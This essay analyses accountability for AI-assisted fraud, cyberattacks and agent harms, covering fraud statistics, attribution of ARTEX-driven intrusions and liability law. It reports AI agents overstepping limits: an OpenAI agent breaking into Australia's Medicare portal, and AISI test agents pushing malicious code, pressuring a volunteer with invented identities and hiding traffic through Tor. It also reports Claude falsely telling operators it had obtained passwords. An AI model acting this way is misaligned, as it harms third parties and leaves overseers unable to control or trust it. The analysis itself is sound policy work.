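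The figure could be too low because many people never report a fraud, and those who do may not know that software wrote the messages they received or that the voice on the phone was synthetic. Some victims do not know they have been defrauded, such as an employee who still believes that a deepfake call came from the chief executive. When the FBI contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment scams in 2025, 78% were unaware that they were being scammed.

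The FBI's own argument for an undercount is weaker. Investment scams whose victims mentioned AI cost $632 million, while all investment scams cost more than $8 billion. The FBI infers from this gap that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved, but the gap would be the same if most of those scams had used no AI. The definition can also produce overcounts, because someone who lost money to an "AI trading bot" would presumably mention AI even if the bot never existed.

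The FBI did not use this category in 2023 or 2024, so the total can't be used to measure growth. The breakdown by type of crime is also incomplete, covering only 13,496 of the 22,364 complaints. In that breakdown, the category closest to the Arup case is business email compromise, in which criminals trick a company into wiring money. Only 135 of the 24,768 complaints in that category mentioned AI, but those 135 reported losses of $30 million.

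Hong Kong police recorded 11,565 technology crimes from January to May 2026 and no deepfake scams, according to figures supplied to the Hong Kong Legislative Council (2026). They keep no separate AI figures for blackmail, because the government regards AI as a tool for committing the offence and not as a category of crime. As a result, nobody can calculate a clearance rate for AI-assisted crime there, and the best available substitutes are the rates for online crime or fraud in general.

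### How often police solve fraud

Spanish police solved 14.6% of the cybercrimes known to them in 2025, according to *In 2025, cybercrime accounted for almost 20% of all crime in Spain* (La Moncloa, the prime minister's office, 2026). Nearly nine in ten of the 488,426 recorded offences were frauds, so the rate is a reasonable but inexact guide to fraud. Police arrested or investigated 19,876 people, about four for every 100 offences.

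The 14.6% figure is a share of reported crimes only, and a "solved" crime did not necessarily lead to a conviction. For both reasons, it is an optimistic estimate of q, the chance of being held responsible. About 76% of suspects were Spanish nationals, which could mean either that most people who defraud Spaniards are Spanish or that Spanish police mostly catch people in Spain.

Hong Kong police recorded 43,212 deception cases in 2025, according to the Anti-Deception Coordination Centre's *Scam Situation in Hong Kong*. If the cases were spread evenly over the year, police made about 17 arrests for every 100 cases in the first eight months, or about five if the mules are excluded. This comparison is rough, because some of those arrests will relate to frauds from earlier years and one arrest can resolve many cases.

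Surveys pick up unreported crime by asking a sample of the public what has happened to them. The Crime Survey for England and Wales estimated 4.5 million frauds against individuals in the year to March 2022. Britain's National Audit Office found that 4,816 fraud offences led to a charge or summons in the same year, or about one for every 930 frauds. The survey's count includes attempts in which the victim lost nothing, so this denominator errs in the opposite direction from Spain's. The survey's estimate for the year to March 2025 was similar, at 4.2 million.

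British survey data also suggest that victims report fewer than one fraud in seven. If the same were true in Spain, the 14.6% would shrink to about 2% of all frauds, before subtracting cases that fail in court. That happens to equal the invented value of q in the earlier worked example, at which liability performed far worse than regulation. Because this combines data from two countries, it is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, but only a very large error would bring q near the 38% at which liability became the better policy in that example.

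International police work can raise the rate. In 2025 the FBI helped Indian police make about 175 arrests in 13 joint operations against call centres. Before one raid, in Noida, complaints connecting the call centre to $48.7 million of losses encouraged Indian investigators to take the case. But Americans filed more than 80,000 complaints about the two main kinds of call-centre fraud that year. A joint operation by members of FRONTIER+, an anti-fraud network of ten Asia-Pacific and other jurisdictions, achieved a higher rate, with 1,858 arrests connected to more than 9,200 cases.

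### Companies with a name and address

A company that sells an AI product under its own name is far easier to hold responsible than a scammer abroad. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices, has brought a series of cases against such companies. In 2024 it alleged that DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged in 2025 that the detector was 53% accurate on general text, and ordered the company to stop making claims it could not support.

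Tracing and identifying the sellers took almost no effort in these cases, because their names were on the advertisements. Noticing the deception was harder, since a customer cannot easily tell whether a detector is right 98% or 53% of the time. The cases show that use-based rules can work well against sellers who lie about their AI products, but they are poor evidence of how well such rules work against people who use AI to deceive others and hide who they are.

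The FTC's case against Rytr, a writing assistant, came closer to regulating a tool for what others might do with it. Rytr could produce detailed customer reviews from very little input, and the FTC alleged in 2024 that some subscribers had used it to generate thousands of reviews. The agency obtained an order that barred Rytr from offering the feature, without having to find the people posting fake reviews. Two of the five commissioners dissented, and one of them, Andrew Ferguson, objected to treating a tool as illegal merely because someone might use it for fraud. In December 2025 the FTC, by then led by Ferguson, set the order aside.

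Ferguson's objection has some merit, because a business could also use Rytr to draft honest reviews for customers to approve. But the order was narrow, since it removed one feature from one product and left the underlying language model alone.

### Freezing the money and making banks pay

Authorities can also intervene at the bank, where they need an account number but not the scammer's name. When a victim reports a transfer quickly enough, an FBI team asks the receiving bank to freeze any money that is left. In 2025 the team made this request in 3,900 incidents involving $1.16 billion, and banks froze $679 million, or 58% of the total.

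Those incidents were 0.4% of the year's complaints, and the frozen money was about 3% of all reported losses. The 58% therefore covers cases in which a freeze seemed worth attempting. But a freeze can also protect people who have not yet complained. After the house buyer's $1.3 million transfer in March 2025, the receiving account stayed under suspicion. The next month a city government in Oregon sent over $6 million to the same account, and its bank recalled the payment. The freeze worked even though the account's owner was another scam victim and the organisers had not been caught.

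Britain has gone further by making payment firms bear the loss. Its rule covers authorised push payment fraud, in which a scammer tricks customers into sending the money themselves. Since 7 October 2024, firms have had to refund most victims up to £85,000 per claim, normally within five business days. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. A firm may deduct up to £100 and may refuse to refund a grossly negligent customer, but neither exception applies if the customer was vulnerable to the scam.

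The equal split matters because the receiving firm opened the mule's account. Before the rule, that firm had little financial reason to look for mules, since the loss usually fell on the victim or the victim's bank. In Shavell's model, the rule replaces a scammer who has a tiny q and few reachable assets with a bank that has a q close to 1 and can pay.

Victims have clearly benefited. The Payment Systems Regulator, which wrote the rule, reported that firms had returned about 88% of the money lost in eligible cases during the first nine months, or some £112 million. It is less clear that the rule has prevented fraud. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, counted about 20% fewer cases in 2024 than in 2023, but the rule was in force for only the last three months of 2024. In the first half of 2025 losses rose by about 12%.

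Banks objected that guaranteed refunds would make customers careless and invite false claims. The £100 deduction and the negligence exception are meant to limit this. Smaller payment firms feared a few large claims could ruin them, and the regulator cut the maximum refund from a planned £415,000 to £85,000 shortly before the rule began. A stronger objection is that banks pay for scams that start elsewhere. UK Finance attributes about 70% of cases to online sources such as social media, yet the platforms contribute nothing to the refunds. The rule therefore gives banks a stronger incentive than platforms to prevent scams, even where a platform could remove a fraudulent advertisement more cheaply than a bank could spot the resulting payment.

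The rule also has large gaps, because it protects only individuals, very small businesses and small charities, and only for payments within the United Kingdom. Arup would have been too large to qualify even if its employee had worked in London.

### Controls on payments or controls on models

If regulators have to rely on gatekeepers because they can't reach scammers, the evidence on fraud favours controlling payments over controlling models. Every scam of this kind needs a way to receive money, but many don't need AI. Even if the true share of losses involving AI were five times the FBI's figure, about four-fifths of losses would not involve AI. A bank can also question a suspicious transfer without knowing whether the voice that requested it was real.

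Rules for the most powerful models would miss much of the AI that scammers use. The face-swapping program in Hong Kong's loan fraud dates from 2022 or 2023, and the Arup meeting was a recording, with no need for live answers to questions. Neither fraud is likely to have needed a model anywhere near the thresholds in SB 1047 or the EU's AI Act. Some suppliers are also hard to find, and a licensing rule would do little about them. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime identified more than ten sellers of deepfake software who advertised on the messaging service Telegram specifically to criminal groups in Southeast Asia, The Record reported.

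The case for acting on models is stronger where AI increases the number of scams. The FBI describes investment scammers who use AI to generate thousands of different conversations at once. A provider that runs the model on its own servers may be able to close a scammer's account before any victim sends money. This is a reason for providers to monitor misuse, which they can do without restricting their models' capabilities.

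Cryptocurrency is a serious weakness in payment controls. Complaints involving cryptocurrency accounted for 54% of all losses reported to the FBI in 2025, and 74% of the losses in complaints that mentioned AI. The British refund rule doesn't cover victims who first move money to a cryptocurrency account in their own name and then send it to the scammer.

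## Cyberattacks: technical evidence, public attribution and arrests

When computers fail, it can be hard to tell whether anyone attacked them. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA), and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights nationwide. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that neither the government nor the companies had found evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the failures.

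That same month, the public learned of real intrusions that had caused no visible damage. The Straits Times' *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026) describes an intrusion into a system that the CIA and at least two other agencies use to study public information. An official said the intrusion had not disrupted critical capabilities.

Officials were trying to calm the public, so their denials about the outages deserve some caution. A specific cause that engineers can check, such as the router maintenance that officials blamed for the grounding, is better evidence than a statement that nobody has found signs of an intruder, because competent intruders try not to leave any. AI can also contribute to outages that involve no attack. It helps researchers find software flaws faster, and companies rush out fixes that can cause failures. The director of national intelligence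 attributed the NSA's outage to this kind of patching, which would mean that AI contributed indirectly and there was no attacker to trace.

### How investigators trace an intrusion

The servers and network addresses an attacker used are often the first clue. In October 2026 Microsoft blamed a break-in affecting customers of ConnectWise, an IT management software company, on a group it calls Storm-0940. According to Greig (2026), in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*, Microsoft did so because network addresses reported by ConnectWise matched ones Microsoft had seen in its own investigations. A match like this can mislead, because attackers rent or hijack servers and unrelated groups sometimes use the same one.

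Similarities to earlier malicious software can also point to an attacker. WannaCry, a program that locked victims' files and demanded payment, spread around the world in May 2017. Within days a Google researcher noticed that an early version shared code with a tool belonging to Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group. The hours when malware was built can suggest where its developers work. In 2014 the security firm FireEye found that a group called APT28 had built about 89% of its malware between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. in the time zone of Moscow and St Petersburg.

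Some hackers reveal who they are by reusing a personal email address or leaving a server open. Others can be traced through the money they steal. After thieves took $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025, the proceeds mixed with money from an earlier theft, which was one sign that North Korea was responsible.

Governments can also spy on the hackers. According to the newspaper de Volkskrant, Dutch intelligence officers got into a Russian group's network in 2014 and watched its members through a security camera in the corridor. Few attributions rest on evidence this strong, and governments that have such evidence rarely want to reveal it.

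Several clues together are convincing only if they are independent. Someone trying to frame another country, as Russian military intelligence did at the 2018 Winter Olympics, can copy a piece of code and change a computer's clock in an afternoon, but faking a money trail as well would take far more effort.

### Naming a group, accusing a government, convicting a person

In the WannaCry case, technical evidence, public attribution and criminal charges came months apart. The shared code gave security firms a reason to suspect Lazarus almost at once. The White House publicly blamed North Korea seven months later, in December 2017. In September 2018 the US Justice Department announced charges against a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok, and published a 179-page affidavit that connected him to email and social media accounts used in several attacks. He has never stood trial.

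A group's name may be little more than a label for intrusions that share servers, tools or habits. Analysts can be almost certain that one group carried out two attacks without knowing who its members are. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) notes that the prefix "Storm" marks groups that are "still developing" and may later receive a proper name. Burke's *China State-Aligned Group Storm-0940 Used Agentic AI* (2026) quotes Microsoft's statement that it "assesses" that Storm-0940 was responsible for the ConnectWise attack.

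Analysts often attach a level of confidence to these judgments. In US intelligence reports, "moderate confidence" means that the information is credible and plausible but not good enough, or not well enough corroborated, to support higher confidence. The phrase describes the quality of the evidence and does not translate into a percentage.

A government decides for itself how much evidence it needs before it accuses another country, and diplomacy may affect the timing. It can impose sanctions or expel diplomats based on intelligence it never publishes. A criminal court needs proof beyond reasonable doubt that a particular person committed the crime, and the defence must be able to challenge the evidence. Prosecutors sometimes have to choose between dropping a charge and exposing an informant. A US indictment is much easier to obtain than a conviction, because a grand jury requires only probable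 cause.

### What code reveals about its author

Programmers have habits of style that can help identify who wrote a piece of code. In *De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry* (2015), Aylin Caliskan-Islam and colleagues trained a classifier on entries to a programming contest and used it to identify who had written other entries. It was right about 94% of the time among 1,600 programmers. In *I Can Find You in Seconds!* (2025), Soohyeon Choi and colleagues set a harder test, giving general-purpose language models only one sample of each person's code. The models were right up to 65% of the time among 500 C++ programmers and up to 69% among 686 Java programmers. Guessing would be right about 0.2% of the time, so this method could give an investigator a useful lead, but roughly one in three identifications would point to the wrong person.

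These programmers had no reason to disguise their style. In *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning* (2019), Erwin Quiring and colleagues wrote software that changed a program's style without changing what it did, and the accuracy of identifying authors fell from 88% to 1%. A hacker who has a language model write the program probably gets much of the same protection without trying.

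Generated code carries traces of the model that wrote it. In *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025), Tamas Bisztray and colleagues collected 32,000 C programs written by eight models. Their classifier identified the right model 95% of the time with five candidates, and 98% of the time when choosing between two closely related OpenAI models. In *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (2025), Norbert Tihanyi and colleagues ran a similar experiment with JavaScript. Accuracy was 96% with five candidates and 88.5% with twenty, and the method still worked after the researchers removed comments and heavily transformed the code.

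An actual investigation would be harder. The classifiers chose from a fixed list of models, so they would attribute a program written by any other model to one on the list. Attackers can also combine code from several models and edit the result. Even a correct attribution only identifies a product that may have millions of users, so investigators would still need the developer's records to find the account.

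### A wider pool of suspects

Investigators also used to treat skill as a clue. A complicated attack on many targets at once suggested a government, because few others had the staff for it. A September 2026 report by Google's Threat Intelligence Group weakens this inference. Google warns that AI is giving attackers with fewer resources the reach of a nation-state (Townsend, 2026, *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*). Jones (2026), in *Threat groups enhance cyberattack capabilities with AI*, adds that so many state-linked and criminal groups now use AI that defenders should expect it to play a role in future attacks. If nearly every suspect uses AI, signs of AI in an attack hardly help investigators choose between them.

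Google is well placed to observe this because its subsidiary Mandiant investigates breaches for the victims, and the company can see how people misuse its own model, Gemini. But the September report is an assessment of many groups by Google's own analysts, and a broad survey is harder for outsiders to check than a detailed account of one attack.

Jones also reports that hackers are stealing credentials for proprietary AI models and taking over the cloud systems of organisations they have broken into. Tracing one of their attacks to an AI account could therefore lead investigators to another victim, just as tracing a fraud to a bank account often leads to a money mule.

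### Anthropic's report on a Chinese espionage campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. It concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. It estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

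Anthropic made the attribution itself, from records of activity on its own service. Such records are strong evidence of how much the AI did because they contain the instructions and show when users sent them. But some of Claude's messages to its operators falsely stated that it had obtained working passwords, so an investigator who believed every entry would overcount the successes.

The records are weaker evidence of who was giving the instructions. Critics complained that Anthropic had not published the network addresses and other technical details that security firms normally share so that potential victims can look for the same intruder and other analysts can test the attribution. Anthropic also did not explain what evidence linked the attackers to the Chinese state. A day after announcing the report, it corrected the announcement, which had said the attackers made thousands of requests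 per second. The corrected version said they made thousands of requests, often several per second. Outsiders had no data to check either version.

Some critics also doubted the AI's role. Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. That doubt looks weaker now, since hackers in 2026 routinely run attacks with very little human involvement. The complaint about missing evidence has held up better, because readers cannot check Anthropic's claim about China, though it may well be right.

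### ARTEX: one tool, many users

ARTEX is an open-source program that directs a team of AI agents to test computer networks for weaknesses. A Chinese engineer calling himself Autumn-27 released it in July 2026 for authorised security testing, but hackers soon used it for other purposes. It contains no AI model, so each user connects one. *ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework Advisory* (gHale, 2026) summarises an FBI notice describing complex break-ins by people with minimal expertise, some of which took less than three hours. The developer withdrew the code on 8 October, but for *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*, Cox (2026) spoke to several people who were still distributing it.

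Between late September and early October, someone used ARTEX against South Korean banks and stole personal data on about 67,000 people. CrowdStrike, an American security firm, based its attribution largely on data the attacker had carelessly left exposed. Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026) says CrowdStrike found open directories on the attacker's servers containing ARTEX settings, histories of Claude Code sessions and the AI's memory files. One session included a request for a security researcher's résumé. Using personal details from this material, CrowdStrike suggested the attacker might be a 26-year-old in China's Guangdong province.

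CrowdStrike drew limited conclusions from this evidence. It had "moderate confidence" that the attacker spoke Chinese and probably wanted money, according to Reuters' *Suspect behind South Korea bank hacks may be 26-year-old in China* (2026), but it could not confirm the connection to the 26-year-old, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools*. CrowdStrike still calls the attacker unknown in the title of *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). South Korean police were not sure whether they were looking for one person or a group, Lee (2026) reported in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*. The résumé could have been for a friend, or it could have been planted. Police could check the lead against university, telephone and employment records, but those records are in China.

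Microsoft based its attribution of the ConnectWise attack on better technical evidence, the matching network addresses, but identified only a group. *AI, Scripts, Operator*, from the security firm Huntress, found the firm's own data consistent with Microsoft's account of an AI-driven attack, with scripted tools and an operator steering them. This gives some support to Microsoft's account of how the attack worked, but less to its claim about who the operator was. China's foreign ministry denied any knowledge of the bank and company attacks linked to ARTEX.

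American officials faced the same problem with the intrusion at the spy agencies. On 24 November, investigators did not know who was responsible, but early signs, including the use of ARTEX, made them suspect China. By early December, officials thought hackers tied to China were most likely behind this intrusion and several other government breaches, according to Constantin (2026), in *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*.

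A tool is stronger evidence of who carried out an attack when other attackers rarely use it. Suppose investigators initially see a 50% chance that Chinese state hackers carried out an intrusion. If those hackers use ARTEX in 30% of their intrusions and everyone else uses it in 2% of theirs, finding ARTEX raises the chance to 94%. If everyone else uses it in 20%, the chance rises only to 60%.

These percentages are invented, but the tool's spread makes the second case more realistic than it would have been in July. Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) counted 2,557 systems that had hosted the program. Microsoft said attackers from various regions were using it (Kapko, *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group*, 2026). The original interface was in Chinese, but other developers have since published versions in other languages. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA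 Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) attributes another set of attacks to a group the firm had already named. The officials' growing confidence about China presumably rested on more than the tool. For example, the security firm SpyCloud had studied a server the hackers appeared to rent.

Proof that a DeepSeek model wrote a piece of code would not rule out many ARTEX users either, because DeepSeek's Flash models dominate on the ARTEX systems that researchers have examined, according to the FBI notice. Working hours are also less useful as evidence, because agents keep working through nights, weekends and holidays. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026) that attackers used to need both intent and skill, but "now you only need the intent".

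However, AI agents leave evidence that human hackers do not. A person breaking into a bank rarely writes down each instruction and the reason for it, but the Korean attacker's software kept session histories. Check Point's researchers looked inside the operators' own consoles. ARTEX also generates a lot of conspicuous network traffic, which makes an attack easier to notice, although the attack may be over before anyone reacts. Joe Lin, who runs a company that builds offensive cyber tools, described this as trading stealth for speed. So far, AI seems to have made careful attackers harder to identify, while making it easier to reconstruct what careless ones did.

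### How often hackers go to prison

American federal courts sentenced 2,590 people between 2014 and 2021 for offences involving hacking, cryptocurrency or the dark web, the part of the internet that people reach with anonymising software. TechTarget's *The prosecution gap* takes the figure from the US Sentencing Commission. That is about 320 people a year, and some of them will have been drug dealers or money launderers who never broke into a computer.

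A widely quoted estimate puts the chance of arrest at 0.3%. The Washington think tank Third Way calculated it in *To Catch a Hacker* (2018) by comparing arrests with complaints to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Third Way thought the true rate might be nearer 0.05%, because many victims never file a complaint.

The estimate is eight years old and was always rough. Most complaints to the FBI concern fraud and other crimes that involve no hacking. The calculation also compares a number of people with a number of incidents. If every offender committed 300 crimes and was then caught, the result would still be about 0.3%. It is therefore a poor estimate of q, the chance of being held responsible, but it does support the weaker conclusion that arrests are rare compared with reported crimes.

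The security company Orange Cyberdefense catalogued 418 police and government actions against cybercrime announced between 2021 and mid-2025, and its researcher Diana Selck-Paulsson reported the results in The Hacker News. Arrests made up 29% of the actions, takedowns of criminal websites and servers 17%, charges 14%, sentences 11% and sanctions 7%. The United States led 45% of the actions. Nobody can calculate a clearance rate from the catalogue, because it doesn't count crimes and omits unannounced actions. It does show that the process tends to stop at extradition. Russians were the largest group, at 23% of the 365 offenders whose nationality was known, and Russia does not extradite its citizens to the United States.

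Successful prosecutions have mostly involved people the United States could arrest or have extradited. Georgia extradited Deniss Zolotarjovs to the United States, where he was sentenced in May 2026 to eight and a half years in prison. He had negotiated with victims on behalf of several ransomware gangs. Morocco extradited Sébastien Raoult, a member of the ShinyHunters group, who was sentenced to three years. According to TechTarget, those convicted have mainly been affiliates and mid-level operators.

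The alleged leaders of cybercrime groups are often known by name but still free. In May 2024 American prosecutors indicted Dmitry Khoroshev as the administrator of LockBit, a ransomware group that took more than $500 million from over 2,500 victims. They had indicted Maksim Yakubets of the group Evil Corp in 2019, with a $5 million reward on offer. Both men are believed to be in Russia. In the prosecutors' view, the first three steps of attribution succeeded in these cases. The fourth failed, and better forensic evidence would not change that. An indictment still limits where the accused can safely travel, since some countries might hand them over.

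Police increasingly target the servers attackers use rather than the attackers themselves. In February 2024, agencies from several countries dismantled LockBit's servers in Operation Cronos, and ransom payments to the group fell by 79% in the following months. In November 2025, one phase of Operation Endgame took down 1,025 servers. Such takedowns need no extradition and can work even when nobody knows who runs the servers, if the servers are in countries willing to help.

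The 79% figure overstates the benefit to the public, because criminals can move to other groups. The number of ransomware groups claiming victims rose from 98 in 2024 to 138 in 2025, and Europol found that replacement infrastructure appears within weeks of each takedown. Disruption temporarily reduces a group's earnings but leaves most of the people involved free to start again.

Tools like ARTEX give police even less to seize. LockBit's affiliates depended on servers the group controlled, whereas each ARTEX user runs a separate copy and chooses which model to connect. In early November, about a month after the developer withdrew the code, researchers could still find more than 1,600 copies running on the open internet.

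## AI agents: harms that no user intended

Whoever ran ARTEX against South Korean banks meant to break into them. In 2026, AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, also attacked computers that nobody had told them to attack. In the two best-documented cases, the organisation running the agent is known, but it is much less clear whether anyone was legally at fault.

### The Medicare breach

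Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a web portal that provides statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare server without an account or password, and read parts of the server's internal files and settings.

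OpenAI detected the breach itself, but slowly. Its security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the email the next afternoon and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure.

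The known harm is small. OpenAI told Services Australia it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, personal information or credentials, or that it deleted anything. This is the company's account of its own agent, but the government's is similar. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the government said the agent had accessed both public and non-public files. Hollingworth adds that three other government systems were potentially compromised. Otherwise, the main harm seems to have been the staff time spent investigating the breach and securing the portal.

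The government set up a taskforce, ordered a rapid review by its agencies, and plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027. As of early December, no one appears to have been prosecuted or sued over the breach.

### A test that went beyond its limits

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in July 2026 while running a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes ten runs in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The volunteer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

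The tester, the developers and the models all contributed. AISI gave the agents open access to the internet, switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and in some runs set up the task wrongly, so that success within the rules appeared impossible to the agent. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that AISI had not explicitly told the agents what not to do online. The developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, had trained the models and allowed AISI to switch off the filters.

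The choice of model also mattered. Anthropic's Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35, while the other five models did so in none of their 44 runs. If the set-up alone had caused the misbehaviour, it should have been spread more evenly. But the comparison is imperfect, because some agents reused accounts left behind by earlier agents, and weaker models may have been unable to do the same things.

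In both cases, the source is known mainly because the organisation running the agent reported it. Services Australia seems not to have known that anyone had been inside its portal until OpenAI emailed it. The software volunteer did notice the malicious code, but it came from invented people, and the agent had sent some of its traffic through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. AISI's own security team spotted that traffic and traced it to the test. If AISI had not reported this, an outside investigator would have faced the usual difficulties of tracing a cyberattack. The two cases are therefore very weak evidence of how often agents cause harm that their operators miss or choose not to report.

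### Finding someone at fault

Criminal law usually requires intent. Under Australia's Criminal Code, gaining unauthorised access to restricted data is a crime only if the person intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. On the published facts, nobody at OpenAI had that intent and knowledge. The Code also allows a court to find that a company had intent if its culture tolerated the offence, but failing to notice one intrusion among billions of runs looks more like carelessness than tolerance.

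To succeed in negligence, a claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused damage as a result. Services Australia could argue that OpenAI gave an agent without the usual safeguards access to the internet and failed to stop it after its first attempt to get non-public data. Better precautions were feasible. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute had added tighter internet controls and real-time monitoring by 1 October, about two months after its own incident.

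OpenAI could reply that few people in June expected an agent to turn a research task into a break-in. AISI, whose job is to look for such behaviour, admitted that it had not anticipated what its agents did a month later. This defence will weaken with each incident that becomes public.

Damage would be harder to prove. Courts are reluctant to compensate financial losses that do not result from an injury or damaged property, and Services Australia's loss was mostly staff time. The agency could also complain about the delay of at least 29 days between OpenAI's internal record of the breach and OpenAI's email, but it would have to show that the delay had made matters worse.

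Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product, even if the manufacturer was careful. It fits the Medicare case poorly because OpenAI was using the agent itself and had not sold it to anyone. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software put on the market after 9 December 2026, would not fit either. Under it, individuals can claim compensation for injury, damaged property and lost or corrupted personal data, whereas this agent read a government agency's files.

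The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have helped victims obtain evidence and prove causation in negligence cases, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. One issue in the renewed debate is who should answer for harm an AI system causes during testing, before anyone has bought it.

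Courts already apply strict liability to some dangerous activities, such as blasting, which makes defendants liable however careful they were. Factkeepers' *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026), republished from The Conversation, argues for extending it to AI operations, so that the companies seeking large revenues from AI also bear its risks. OpenAI would then have to compensate Services Australia for any loss the agency could prove. Australia would probably need a new statute for this, because its High Court absorbed the main common-law rule of this kind into negligence in 1994.

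Strict liability would still not address a near miss, because there would be no harm for a court to compensate. AISI faced no claim for damages because the volunteer refused, although AISI said that in several cases the margin between failure and success had been narrow. A regulator could require better precautions after such an incident.

Another approach is to treat an AI agent like an employee. Employers usually have to pay for wrongs their staff commit in the course of their work, even if the employer never wanted those wrongs committed. This rule would suit the Medicare case, because the agent broke in while doing the research OpenAI had assigned. But the rule applies only if an employee has committed a legal wrong, and software can't commit one because it is not a legal person. In 2024 Australia's High Court refused to extend the rule beyond employment.

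Courts can avoid this problem by treating the software's actions as the company's own. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about fares, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay. The same reasoning would make the Medicare intrusion OpenAI's act, but would not establish the intent needed for a crime or the damage needed for a negligence claim.

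### The SAFE AI Act and the developer's objection

Some members of the US Congress want to make such claims easier. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican, would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call this liability regime "ambitious" and note that most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would also make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. A bipartisan group of senators wants both users and makers of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability, as Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports.

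Developers can object that the deployer decides what task to give an agent, what it can connect to and how closely anyone watches it. AISI made all of these choices in its test. If Anthropic had to pay for everything Mythos 5 did there, AISI would have less financial reason to fix its own controls. The objection does not apply in the Medicare case, because OpenAI was both developer and deployer.

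Many future cases will fall in between, with a business running an agent on a developer's service. Legislators could let the victim claim the full amount from the developer and let the developer recover a share from the business. The victim would then have a defendant who is easy to find and able to pay, and the business would still have a reason to be careful. This would work less well for open-weight models, whose developers usually have no contract with whoever deploys them.

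The word "unintended" could also cause disputes. A hacker may claim that an agent acted on its own, while a developer facing a lawsuit would have reason to argue that the user wanted the attack. Whether an intrusion was covered would depend on the agent's instructions, so both sides would need reliable records of them.

Liability could also discourage companies from reporting what their agents have done, and only a large penalty for concealment would outweigh this. If a company would owe $1 million for a breach that an outsider had a 5% chance of tracing to it, the penalty would have to be at least $19 million on top of the damages. (These figures are invented and ignore effects on the company's reputation.) A large developer could pay that, unlike most scammers. But a company that never checks its records has nothing to conceal, so legislators would also have to require companies to check.

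Incident reporting may not remain voluntary for long. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists mandatory incident reporting among the main elements of the SAFE AI Act. In Britain, *Guardrails for growth* (House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) lists incident reporting, liability and controls on companies' internal use of AI among ten gaps.

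### Identifiers and action logs

In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed identifiers that would let websites and other services recognize AI agents. An identifier could also specify the system and the people or companies responsible for it. The user's name would not have to be shown to every website, because the deployer could keep it and disclose it to investigators when the law required.

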